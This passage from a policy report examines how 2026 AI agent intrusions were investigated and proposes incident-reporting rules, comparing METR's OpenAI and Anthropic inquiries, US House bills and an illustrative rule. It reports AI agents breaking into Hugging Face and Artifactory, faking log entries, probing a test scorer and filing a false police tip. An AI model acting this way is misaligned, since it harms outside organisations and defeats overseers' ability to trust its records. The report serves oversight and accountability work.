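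Its best-known report, *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), examined an intrusion in which hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at 22 organisations. The State Department noticed it before Microsoft did. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate.

The board also got Microsoft to correct its public account. In September 2023 Microsoft had written that the key probably got out in a record of a software crash. The company later found no evidence of this, but it did not amend its post until March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it. By comparison, Anthropic revised its July account of its own incidents after about six weeks.

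The board had no subpoena power, so it could review the Microsoft intrusion only because Microsoft cooperated. In January 2025 the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board, which was partway through its review of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into US telephone companies. No successor appears to have examined any of the AI intrusions of 2026.

### What METR and Redwood could see at OpenAI

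The Decoder reported that OpenAI chose METR to assess how its models had behaved in the Hugging Face intrusion. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms of the assessment in unusual detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research.

OpenAI set the investigation's scope as June 26 to July 13. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives a start date of July 7, which is close to the period covered in practice because nearly all the transcripts dated from then or later. OpenAI told the investigators that it chose June 26 because that was when a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory. If so, agents had that access nine days before OpenAI's responders discovered it and one day before the June 27 alert. The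 scope did not include confirming whether this was the first such access.

The two sides agreed that the investigation would cover seven questions about which models took part and what the agents did and why. It excluded the message boards that agents had used since May, the further compromise of OpenAI's own systems after July 13, the extent of the security damage, the safeguards, and how well OpenAI had investigated and fixed the problem. The investigators did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and were not asked to check it, so their work does not confirm OpenAI's timeline of who knew what, the part that matters most for a reporting rule.

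OpenAI initially planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After Wijk and colleagues pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total, and eventually gave them every transcript that matched a simple search for the main message board, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators tested how complete this set was by trying to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that they had a little over 90% of the activity on the board. They say the extra data led them to expand and revise the report significantly.

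They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. But they could not search OpenAI's systems directly, and they could not run the research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. Locking away a dangerous model is sensible, but it prevented them from rerunning the model from points in a transcript, which Anthropic had done with one of its own models. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, by Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, lists access to the system itself as something investigators may need, along with activity logs and information about the agent's tools.

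The records were less secure than a flight recorder. Agents had gained administrator rights over a cluster running Artifactory by July 19, so they could have altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on July 20. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had faked. The investigators found only small, obvious fakes and thought large-scale tampering unlikely, but they could not rule it out. An AI developer could reduce this risk by sending a copy of every log to storage that its agents cannot access.

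The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so the investigators had to rely on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. Those agents made errors, including missing a large amount of data for one chart, and the investigators could not rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading. A model from another developer would have been a better choice for at least some of the checking.

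Despite these limits, the inquiry changed how the public understood the case. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, whereas early coverage, including The Decoder's, had described the attack as an attempt to steal test solutions. Wijk and colleagues also reported that the agents' instructions allowed only one intended way of solving each task. Forlini noted that OpenAI's own report left out the prompt.

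### Who paid and who controlled publication

METR depends on donations, and its standard policy is to refuse payment from companies for independent assessments. It did accept free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for the Hugging Face inquiry. Money probably influenced METR less than the need to be invited back. Wijk and colleagues write that the risk of discouraging developers from bringing in outsiders affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. NTSB investigators do not face this pressure because an airline cannot refuse the next investigation.

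OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, although METR could describe the terms and say whether important material was missing. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the published version. OpenAI also removed some details of how the main model was trained and used, which could matter a great deal in explaining the model's behaviour.

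Anthropic's terms have varied even more. The table compares them with OpenAI's.

| METR's work | Scope | Access | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion, August | Seven questions about the agents' behaviour | About 1,300 transcripts, the main message board and nine researchers | OpenAI could redact any non-public information |
| Review of Anthropic's August risk report | One section of the report | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part |
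| Anthropic's four intrusions | The four cases | Wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks | Not public |
| AI research at Anthropic, November | How much AI speeds up research; not incidents | Internal data and staff interviews | Anthropic could redact any non-public information |
| Embedded evaluators, from October | Risks, incidents and company practices | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | No veto; redactions only in narrow categories |

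Whether a company has the right to redact an outside review does not show how much it will remove. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) records that Anthropic could have blocked the review but made no redactions. Anthropic had no stated veto over METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check, in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

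### METR's inquiry into Anthropic's intrusions

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, dated September 9, 2026, announced the company's agreement with METR. The prospect of outside scrutiny had already helped bring the January intrusion to light. Eight weeks from the announcement was November 4, although SecurityWeek describes that period as only an initial engagement. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out that METR's November 5 report was separate from this inquiry. METR had apparently published no findings on the four cases by December.

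Anthropic's arrangement to embed METR staff, announced on October 15, could be more useful for future incidents. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it does not reveal the withheld information, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR had proposed that developers also allow private interviews with staff.

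METR still cannot access customer data, details of model architecture or legally privileged material. The exclusion of privileged material could matter most after an incident. If Anthropic's lawyers direct the internal investigation, as National Law Review recommends developers consider, METR could read the transcripts but perhaps not the company's analysis of who ignored a warning.

Anthropic compares the scheme to the resident examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Unlike a bank, however, Anthropic chose its examiner, METR. It gives other evaluators less access, and SecureBio, which reviews biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes.

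### Official inquiries

Parliaments and legislative committees can obtain evidence a company would rather withhold, but they rarely have the staff to analyse millions of lines of logs. The emails and messages released in the Australian parliament in November show to the minute when OpenAI gave notice of the Medicare break-in. They are weaker evidence of when OpenAI first knew about it, because the government depended on what the company told it.

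US Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion in September. Unlike METR, Senate committees can issue subpoenas and question executives under oath. These powers could help establish whether managers knew about the message board before July, a question outside METR's scope. However, a senator does not have to publish technical findings, and executives who expect hostile questions on television may be less forthcoming than the nine researchers who spoke to METR.

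### Audit duties in Illinois and California

An investigation normally starts with a known event, whereas an audit can check whether a company has missed events or left them out of its reports. This is especially useful when the affected organisations haven't noticed the events themselves.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits of large AI developers from 2028. How much these audits help with incident reports will depend on what the auditors have to test. If they only check compliance with the act, they might confirm that a developer reported every incident large enough for the law to cover, but not look at smaller intrusions.

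California's two bills focus more on who does the checking. AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and would give the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. SB 813, as introduced the same year, would let the Attorney General approve private bodies to certify AI models, and developers that obtained a certificate would gain a defence against some lawsuits. As introduced, neither bill would require every developer to open its incident logs or have its published counts checked. A certifying body could require this as a condition of certification, but developers could avoid the requirement by not seeking certification.

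An audit of incident counts would need its own instructions, under which the auditor should choose the sample, have access to the raw logs, and plant incidents to test whether the developer's search finds them. Checking that a spreadsheet of incidents adds up to the published total would be much cheaper, but it would show almost nothing about incidents missing from the spreadsheet.

### The case for a permanent investigation body

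The Hugging Face case is the best argument for a permanent investigative body. OpenAI and Hugging Face published different accounts of how the agents got in, and METR's agreement did not cover the extent of the compromise. An investigator with powers like the NTSB's could have made both companies, along with Modal and JFrog, parties to the investigation and compared their records. It could also have examined events from May, when agents first misused Hugging Face tokens, instead of accepting the dates OpenAI chose.

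The body that investigates incidents should be separate from the agencies that test models or write guidance for testing them. The UK AI Security Institute ran one of the tests that went wrong, so it could not credibly investigate that case alone. In the United States, NIST would have a similar difficulty if an investigation found fault with the practices it recommends.

Independent experts are hard to find, because few people outside the developers understand their systems well, and many who do have worked for one of them or own its shares. The party system partly solves this by letting an investigator use a company's engineers without letting them write the conclusions. Auditing a whole company also takes more than a small team. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*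 that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that whatever they have no time to read will go unreviewed. But three people produced a useful account of a single incident in six days on site, with a lot of help from AI.

Developers also have good reasons for some secrecy. Anthropic described its November redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A report on an intrusion can usually omit more of this information than a report on the pace of research, but not all of it, because how a company trained a model may be part of the cause. The NTSB has a workable compromise for its most sensitive evidence, cockpit recordings. It listens to them and may publish a transcript, but it does not release the audio. An AI investigator could similarly read everything, publish its reasoning and list what it had withheld.

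The cost depends mostly on how many cases the public body takes. The METR inquiry involved $400,000 of model use, or about $300 per transcript. At that rate, reviewing the 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's wide search would cost almost $150 billion. The transcripts from the Hugging Face case were exceptionally long, so the true figure would be far lower, but no public body could examine everything in that depth. The body would have to investigate a few serious or puzzling incidents a year and leave routine checks to auditors. A levy on all large developers could pay for this without letting any of them choose its own investigator.

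Congress would need to create the body by statute to give it subpoena power and some protection from sudden closure, both of which the Cyber Safety Review Board lacked.

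## Proposed reporting rules for AI testing

Three bills in the US House of Representatives would require AI developers to report incidents to the federal government. Their reporting provisions would not require developers to tell the organisations affected by their agents, so a company in Hugging Face's position would still depend on the developer choosing to tell it or on its own investigation. The bills differ in many other ways, including whether an intrusion that starts during a test counts as a reportable incident.

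None of the three had become law by early December 2026, and any bill that Congress does not pass by January 3 lapses. Democrats will then hold majorities in both chambers, of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that House Democrats want new security rules for AI companies, while Republicans complain that the government is not enforcing existing laws. Crowell & Moring (2026), in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, sees some room for agreement but considers the timing uncertain because President Trump will still be in office.

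### What the proposals would require

The earliest of the bills is the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), or H.R. 9477. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on June 25, and the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *AI Incident Reporting Act*, 2026). A developer would have to report within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that one of several listed activities had occurred. These include a model trying to evade human oversight, get around safeguards or obtain unauthorised access to systems. Some items on the list are capabilities, such as the ability to speed up offensive cyber operations, so a developer might have to report a test result even if the model had done nothing wrong.

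The bill exempts behaviour during testing from reporting only if an evaluation designed to elicit it was the sole cause, the model is not in production use, and the behaviour does not suggest similar conduct in deployment. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking only of practice machines, and OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.6 Sol. The Hugging Face intrusion would therefore probably have been reportable, although the bill was written before it happened. The bill also covers near misses in which only luck or a third party prevented an incident that would have posed a serious risk to national security or public safety.

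The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), or H.R. 9925, takes the term "critical safety incident" and much of its definition from California's SB 53, but drops California's requirement that a "loss of control" of a model cause death or injury. Each of the more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI described to California's Attorney General might therefore be reportable under the federal wording, although the bill does not define loss of control and OpenAI may have used the phrase more loosely.

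A developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it had occurred. Reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive copies. Members of the public could use the same channel, so an affected organisation could alert the government directly. The definition of an incident has an exception for tests only in the part that covers deception.

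Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that it was referred to two committees, and Crowell & Moring counted 11 co-sponsors by November 18. The Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) quotes one co-sponsor, Erin Houchin, describing the Hugging Face intrusion as the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". The bill would keep reports confidential, however, and require only an anonymised annual summary for Congress and the president, starting by 2028.

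The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give developers 15 days to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security. The department could then order them to slow or shut down the system. Moran and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the bill on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it was still in the Homeland Security Committee on November 26, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

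OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for national rules, and Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would require large developers to report "major safety incidents" to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of a listed kind. Since Anthropic would be subject to these rules, Congress should look closely at what counts as "major". The draft would let the government ask a court to halt a model at a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. If the threshold for a "major" incident were similar, none of the known 2026 cases would qualify.

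| Proposal | Trigger | Clock | Recipient | Tests | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Listed behaviour, capabilities and serious near misses | 7 days from knowledge or reasonable belief | Commerce | Narrow exception | Bars states from using a report against its author |
| FRONTIER Act | Critical safety incident, including any loss of control | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Commerce, or law enforcement if imminent | Exception for deception tests only | Overrides state reporting rules; the November revision would keep stronger ones |
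| AI Kill Switch Act | Interference with shutdown, concealment, loss of control, 10 deaths or $100 million of damage | 15 days from awareness | Homeland Security | Excludes red-teaming and "other structured testing" | Exempts reports from state records laws |
| Anthropic's draft | Major safety incidents | 72 hours for outside evaluators | Commerce | Unclear | Overrides some state reporting rules |

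Other proposals in Congress are less specific or narrower. Crowell & Moring describe a framework by Senator Maria Cantwell that would require prompt reports when a developer loses control of autonomous agents or a critical safeguard fails. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* covers a November 18 bill that would create an investigation board without enforcement powers.

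### Would the Kill Switch Act cover the Hugging Face intrusion?

The Kill Switch Act's sponsors cited the Hugging Face intrusion when they announced the bill, but the bill was not drafted in response. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) notes that the posted draft is dated July 13. Hugging Face announced the intrusion three days later, and OpenAI did not publicly identify its models as the source until July 21.

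The bill counts an event as an incident only if it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* concludes that an event identical to the Hugging Face attack would not appear to trigger the new emergency powers. This is the natural reading, because ExploitGym had set tasks and an automated scorer, and the agents attacked Hugging Face while working on those tasks.

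However, the bill defines red-teaming as structured testing in "a controlled environment". The agents had reached the public internet three days before they ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, so the attack itself no longer fitted the definition. OpenAI would have had to rely on "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. Courts often read a general phrase in light of the specific example beside it, and on that approach the other testing would also have to be controlled.

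OpenAI could answer that red-teaming is only one kind of structured testing under the bill. If a controlled environment is one of the extra conditions that make structured testing count as red-teaming, then structured testing can also take place outside a controlled environment, and the exclusion covers it.

The bill might also cover unreleased models, although Broadband Breakfast reads it as covering only systems offered to third parties, which would exclude the research model behind most of the attack. The requirement to offer a system to others is in the definition of a covered company, while the definition of covered technology depends only on computing costs above $100 million. OpenAI would qualify as a covered company through the models it sells, so an expensive internal model could arguably count as covered technology.

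If the exclusion did not apply, the rest of the definition would be easier to satisfy. The definition covers a model pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, and METR and Redwood's investigators found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked.

The exclusion would probably let a developer justify staying silent. Oddly, agents that disabled monitoring during ordinary work inside OpenAI would be covered even if they never touched an outside system, while a break-in at another company might not be. The Office of Rep. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill* lists learning from failures as a purpose of the reporting duty, but most of the known failures in 2026 happened in tests. The sponsors could fix this by ending the exclusion as soon as a test affects a system whose owner did not agree to take part, much as the FAA's exception for rocket tests ends when outside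 property is damaged.

### Replacing state laws or adding to them

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that generally applicable laws would remain in force, so California could presumably still have sued OpenAI for public nuisance.

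Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, supports the bill because the sponsors narrowed this clause to catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan. ARI, an AI policy group, objects that the clause would take effect immediately and never expire, while the federal system of private verifiers would take years to build. The gap could be shorter for incident reporting, because the Commerce Department would have 180 days to open its reporting channel. If state duties ended on the day of enactment, developers might have no office to report to until the channel opened.

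On November 19 Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. The full text had not appeared by November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The revision leaves open who would decide whether a state law is more protective. That could be hard to judge for reporting rules, which can be strict in one respect and lenient in another. A Utah bill that failed this year would have given developers 15 days to report, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). If Utah passed a law with that deadline but a broader trigger than the federal law's, reports under it would arrive later but cover more events.

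### What researchers would add

House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes a voluntary programme at NIST for collecting AI flaws and failures, with a national database. This partly matches Wei and Heim's advice to keep learning and accountability in separate systems. An engineer could report a near miss to NIST without starting the mandatory process at the Commerce Department, although their employer might still worry about lawsuits.

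Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan recommend what developers should keep for investigators. Their recommendations would fill a gap in the House bills, whose reporting provisions set no minimum period for keeping the logs of ordinary test runs. The Kill Switch Act requires a developer to preserve a system's records only after the government issues an emergency order. By then, the logs from an early intrusion could be gone. Pustozerova and colleagues see the same risk in the EU AI Act's six-month minimum.

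The proposed national security incident regime sets a 24-hour deadline, a third of the FRONTIER Act's normal period. This suits an intrusion that is still under way, but is much less suitable for a capability found in a laboratory test, because engineers may need several days to repeat the result.

### Objections and replies

A broad trigger could produce more reports than an agency can handle. This is especially a risk under the AI Incident Reporting Act, because capabilities can trigger a report and developers measure them constantly. A trigger based on effects on outside organisations should produce fewer reports. Representative Scott Franklin, quoted by the Office of Rep. Obernolte, says the FRONTIER Act would cover a "handful" of companies, whereas CISA's proposed rule for critical infrastructure would cover about 316,000 organisations. A rule can also let a developer combine events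 with the same cause in one report to the government.

Attackers might also learn from reports how to exploit a flaw. The Kill Switch Act and the AI Incident Reporting Act exempt reports from public records requests, and the FRONTIER Act allows only officials who need the information to see them. But the FRONTIER Act lets every state attorney general request copies, which could put the same sensitive report in dozens of offices. It would be safer to leave technical details out of the first notice to government and send them directly to the organisation that has to fix the flaw.

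Developers might test less if each test could lead to an embarrassing report, and the public would then know less about what their models can do. The Kill Switch Act avoids this problem by excluding tests, but the exclusion is too broad. It would be better to apply the same duty to training, testing and internal use, so that a developer could not escape it by running fewer evaluations. The AI Incident Reporting Act bars the use of a report as evidence against its author, which gives developers some reassurance, but they remain liable for anything a plaintiff can prove independently. It is unknown how much reporting duties would discourage AI testing.

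The cost to small developers is a reasonable concern. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade group CCIA, warned that inconsistent state rules burden smaller businesses most. CCIA also estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But Broadband Breakfast notes that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster AI adoption, so the figure helps little in judging what an incident report would cost.

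All three House bills mainly cover large developers or powerful models, which spares most start-ups. But a ten-person company using someone else's model can also let an agent into a hospital's network. A compromise would require a short notice from everyone who runs such an agent, and a full investigation only from large developers.

### An illustrative rule

The following rule is an illustration. Nobody has proposed it in this form, but each part has a precedent in a law, official guidance or an established reporting system.

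| Part | Illustrative rule | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any uninstructed effect on an outside organisation's systems, data or procedures, whether or not harm followed | Federal guidance on control incidents |
| Duty-holder | Whoever runs the agent | The aircraft operator in US accident reporting |
| Search | Check the logs of every run within seven days | Flight data monitoring by EU airlines |
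| First notice | A few lines, within 24 hours of a reasonable belief | NIS2 for the length; CIRCIA for the starting point |
| Recipients | The affected organisation and one federal office | Britain's rules for critical suppliers to financial firms |
| Follow-up, minor case | A one-page explanation within 30 days | The EU Code of Practice, which sets deadlines by type of harm |
| Follow-up, grave case | An update within 72 hours of the same belief, then a full report a month later | NIS2 |
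| Near misses | A separate log, shared anonymously with a body that cannot punish | NASA's reporting system for pilots |
| Protection | No use of the notice as evidence against its author; ordinary logs stay available | CIRCIA |
| Sanction | A civil penalty for failing to report | California's SB 53 |

An effect on an outside organisation would count as uninstructed unless the operator's instructions clearly called for that act against that organisation. Claude Opus 4.7's attack would count as uninstructed because the model's instructions concerned only the fictional company. The same would apply if an agent obeyed hidden text on a web page, since its operator had not written the text. Reading a public page in the ordinary way would not count as an effect. A case would be grave if the agent gained unauthorised access, copied private data, or changed or deleted anything.

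The false police tip in Philadelphia would be a minor case. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the form on July 18, so Anthropic would have had to find the submission by July 25 and tell the police by July 26, which is 73 days earlier than it did. The notice could have consisted of the submitted text, the time, the web address and a contact at Anthropic. The police could then have found the message in their spam filter and deleted it. In a one-page explanation due by August 25, Anthropic would have said that the model's instructions did not prohibit submitting forms.

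The Hugging Face case would count as grave, and the rule would have helped most before the July intrusion. On May 13, an OpenAI agent used a Hugging Face user's exposed access token without permission. The rule would have required OpenAI to find this by May 20 and notify Hugging Face by May 21, 51 days before agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face could then have cancelled the token, looked for others like it, and kept a contact at OpenAI. These steps might not have prevented the intrusion, because the July agents used different methods.

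The weekly search would have been far too slow to catch the intrusion while it was happening. A search on the seventh day after July 11 would have led to a notice by July 19, one day before the actual notice and six days after the attack ended. OpenAI would then have had to provide an update by July 21 and a full report by August 21. It would also have had to notify the other organisations whose services the agents used, including Modal, which could have warned its customer.

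The paperwork would take a large developer fairly little staff time. Suppose it has 200 minor cases and five grave ones a year, and spends five hours on each minor case and 400 on each grave one. The total is 3,000 hours, or about one and a half full-time jobs. If ten developers reported at that rate, the federal office would receive about 40 first notices a week. Searching the logs would take much more time. Anthropic's wide search flagged 9.2 million transcripts, and spending one minute on each would take about 77 people a year. Developers would have to let AI models do most of the reading, and those models miss some cases.

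The rules would also burden affected organisations. If an agent signed up for 500 newsletters, the developer could send the government one combined report, but 500 organisations would each receive a notice about something trivial. Some would delete it as spam, and might do the same with a serious warning later. Setting a minimum level of seriousness for notices would reduce their number, but it would bring back the problem of letting the developer decide what is serious.

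The exception for reading public pages could exempt real nuisances from reporting. Each of the tens of thousands of requests that OpenAI's agents sent to Vanderbilt University would look harmless on its own. The rule would need a limit on the volume of requests, which a developer could check automatically.

The rule's most serious failure is in the Artifactory case. Responders found on July 5 that something had taken control of Artifactory, which was on OpenAI's own network. Under this rule, OpenAI could have recorded the compromise in the near-miss log and resumed testing two days later without telling anyone. The rule could require immediate notice to the federal office whenever an agent gains administrator-level control without permission, even if no outside organisation is involved. The FRONTIER Act might already require this, depending on what "loss of control" means.
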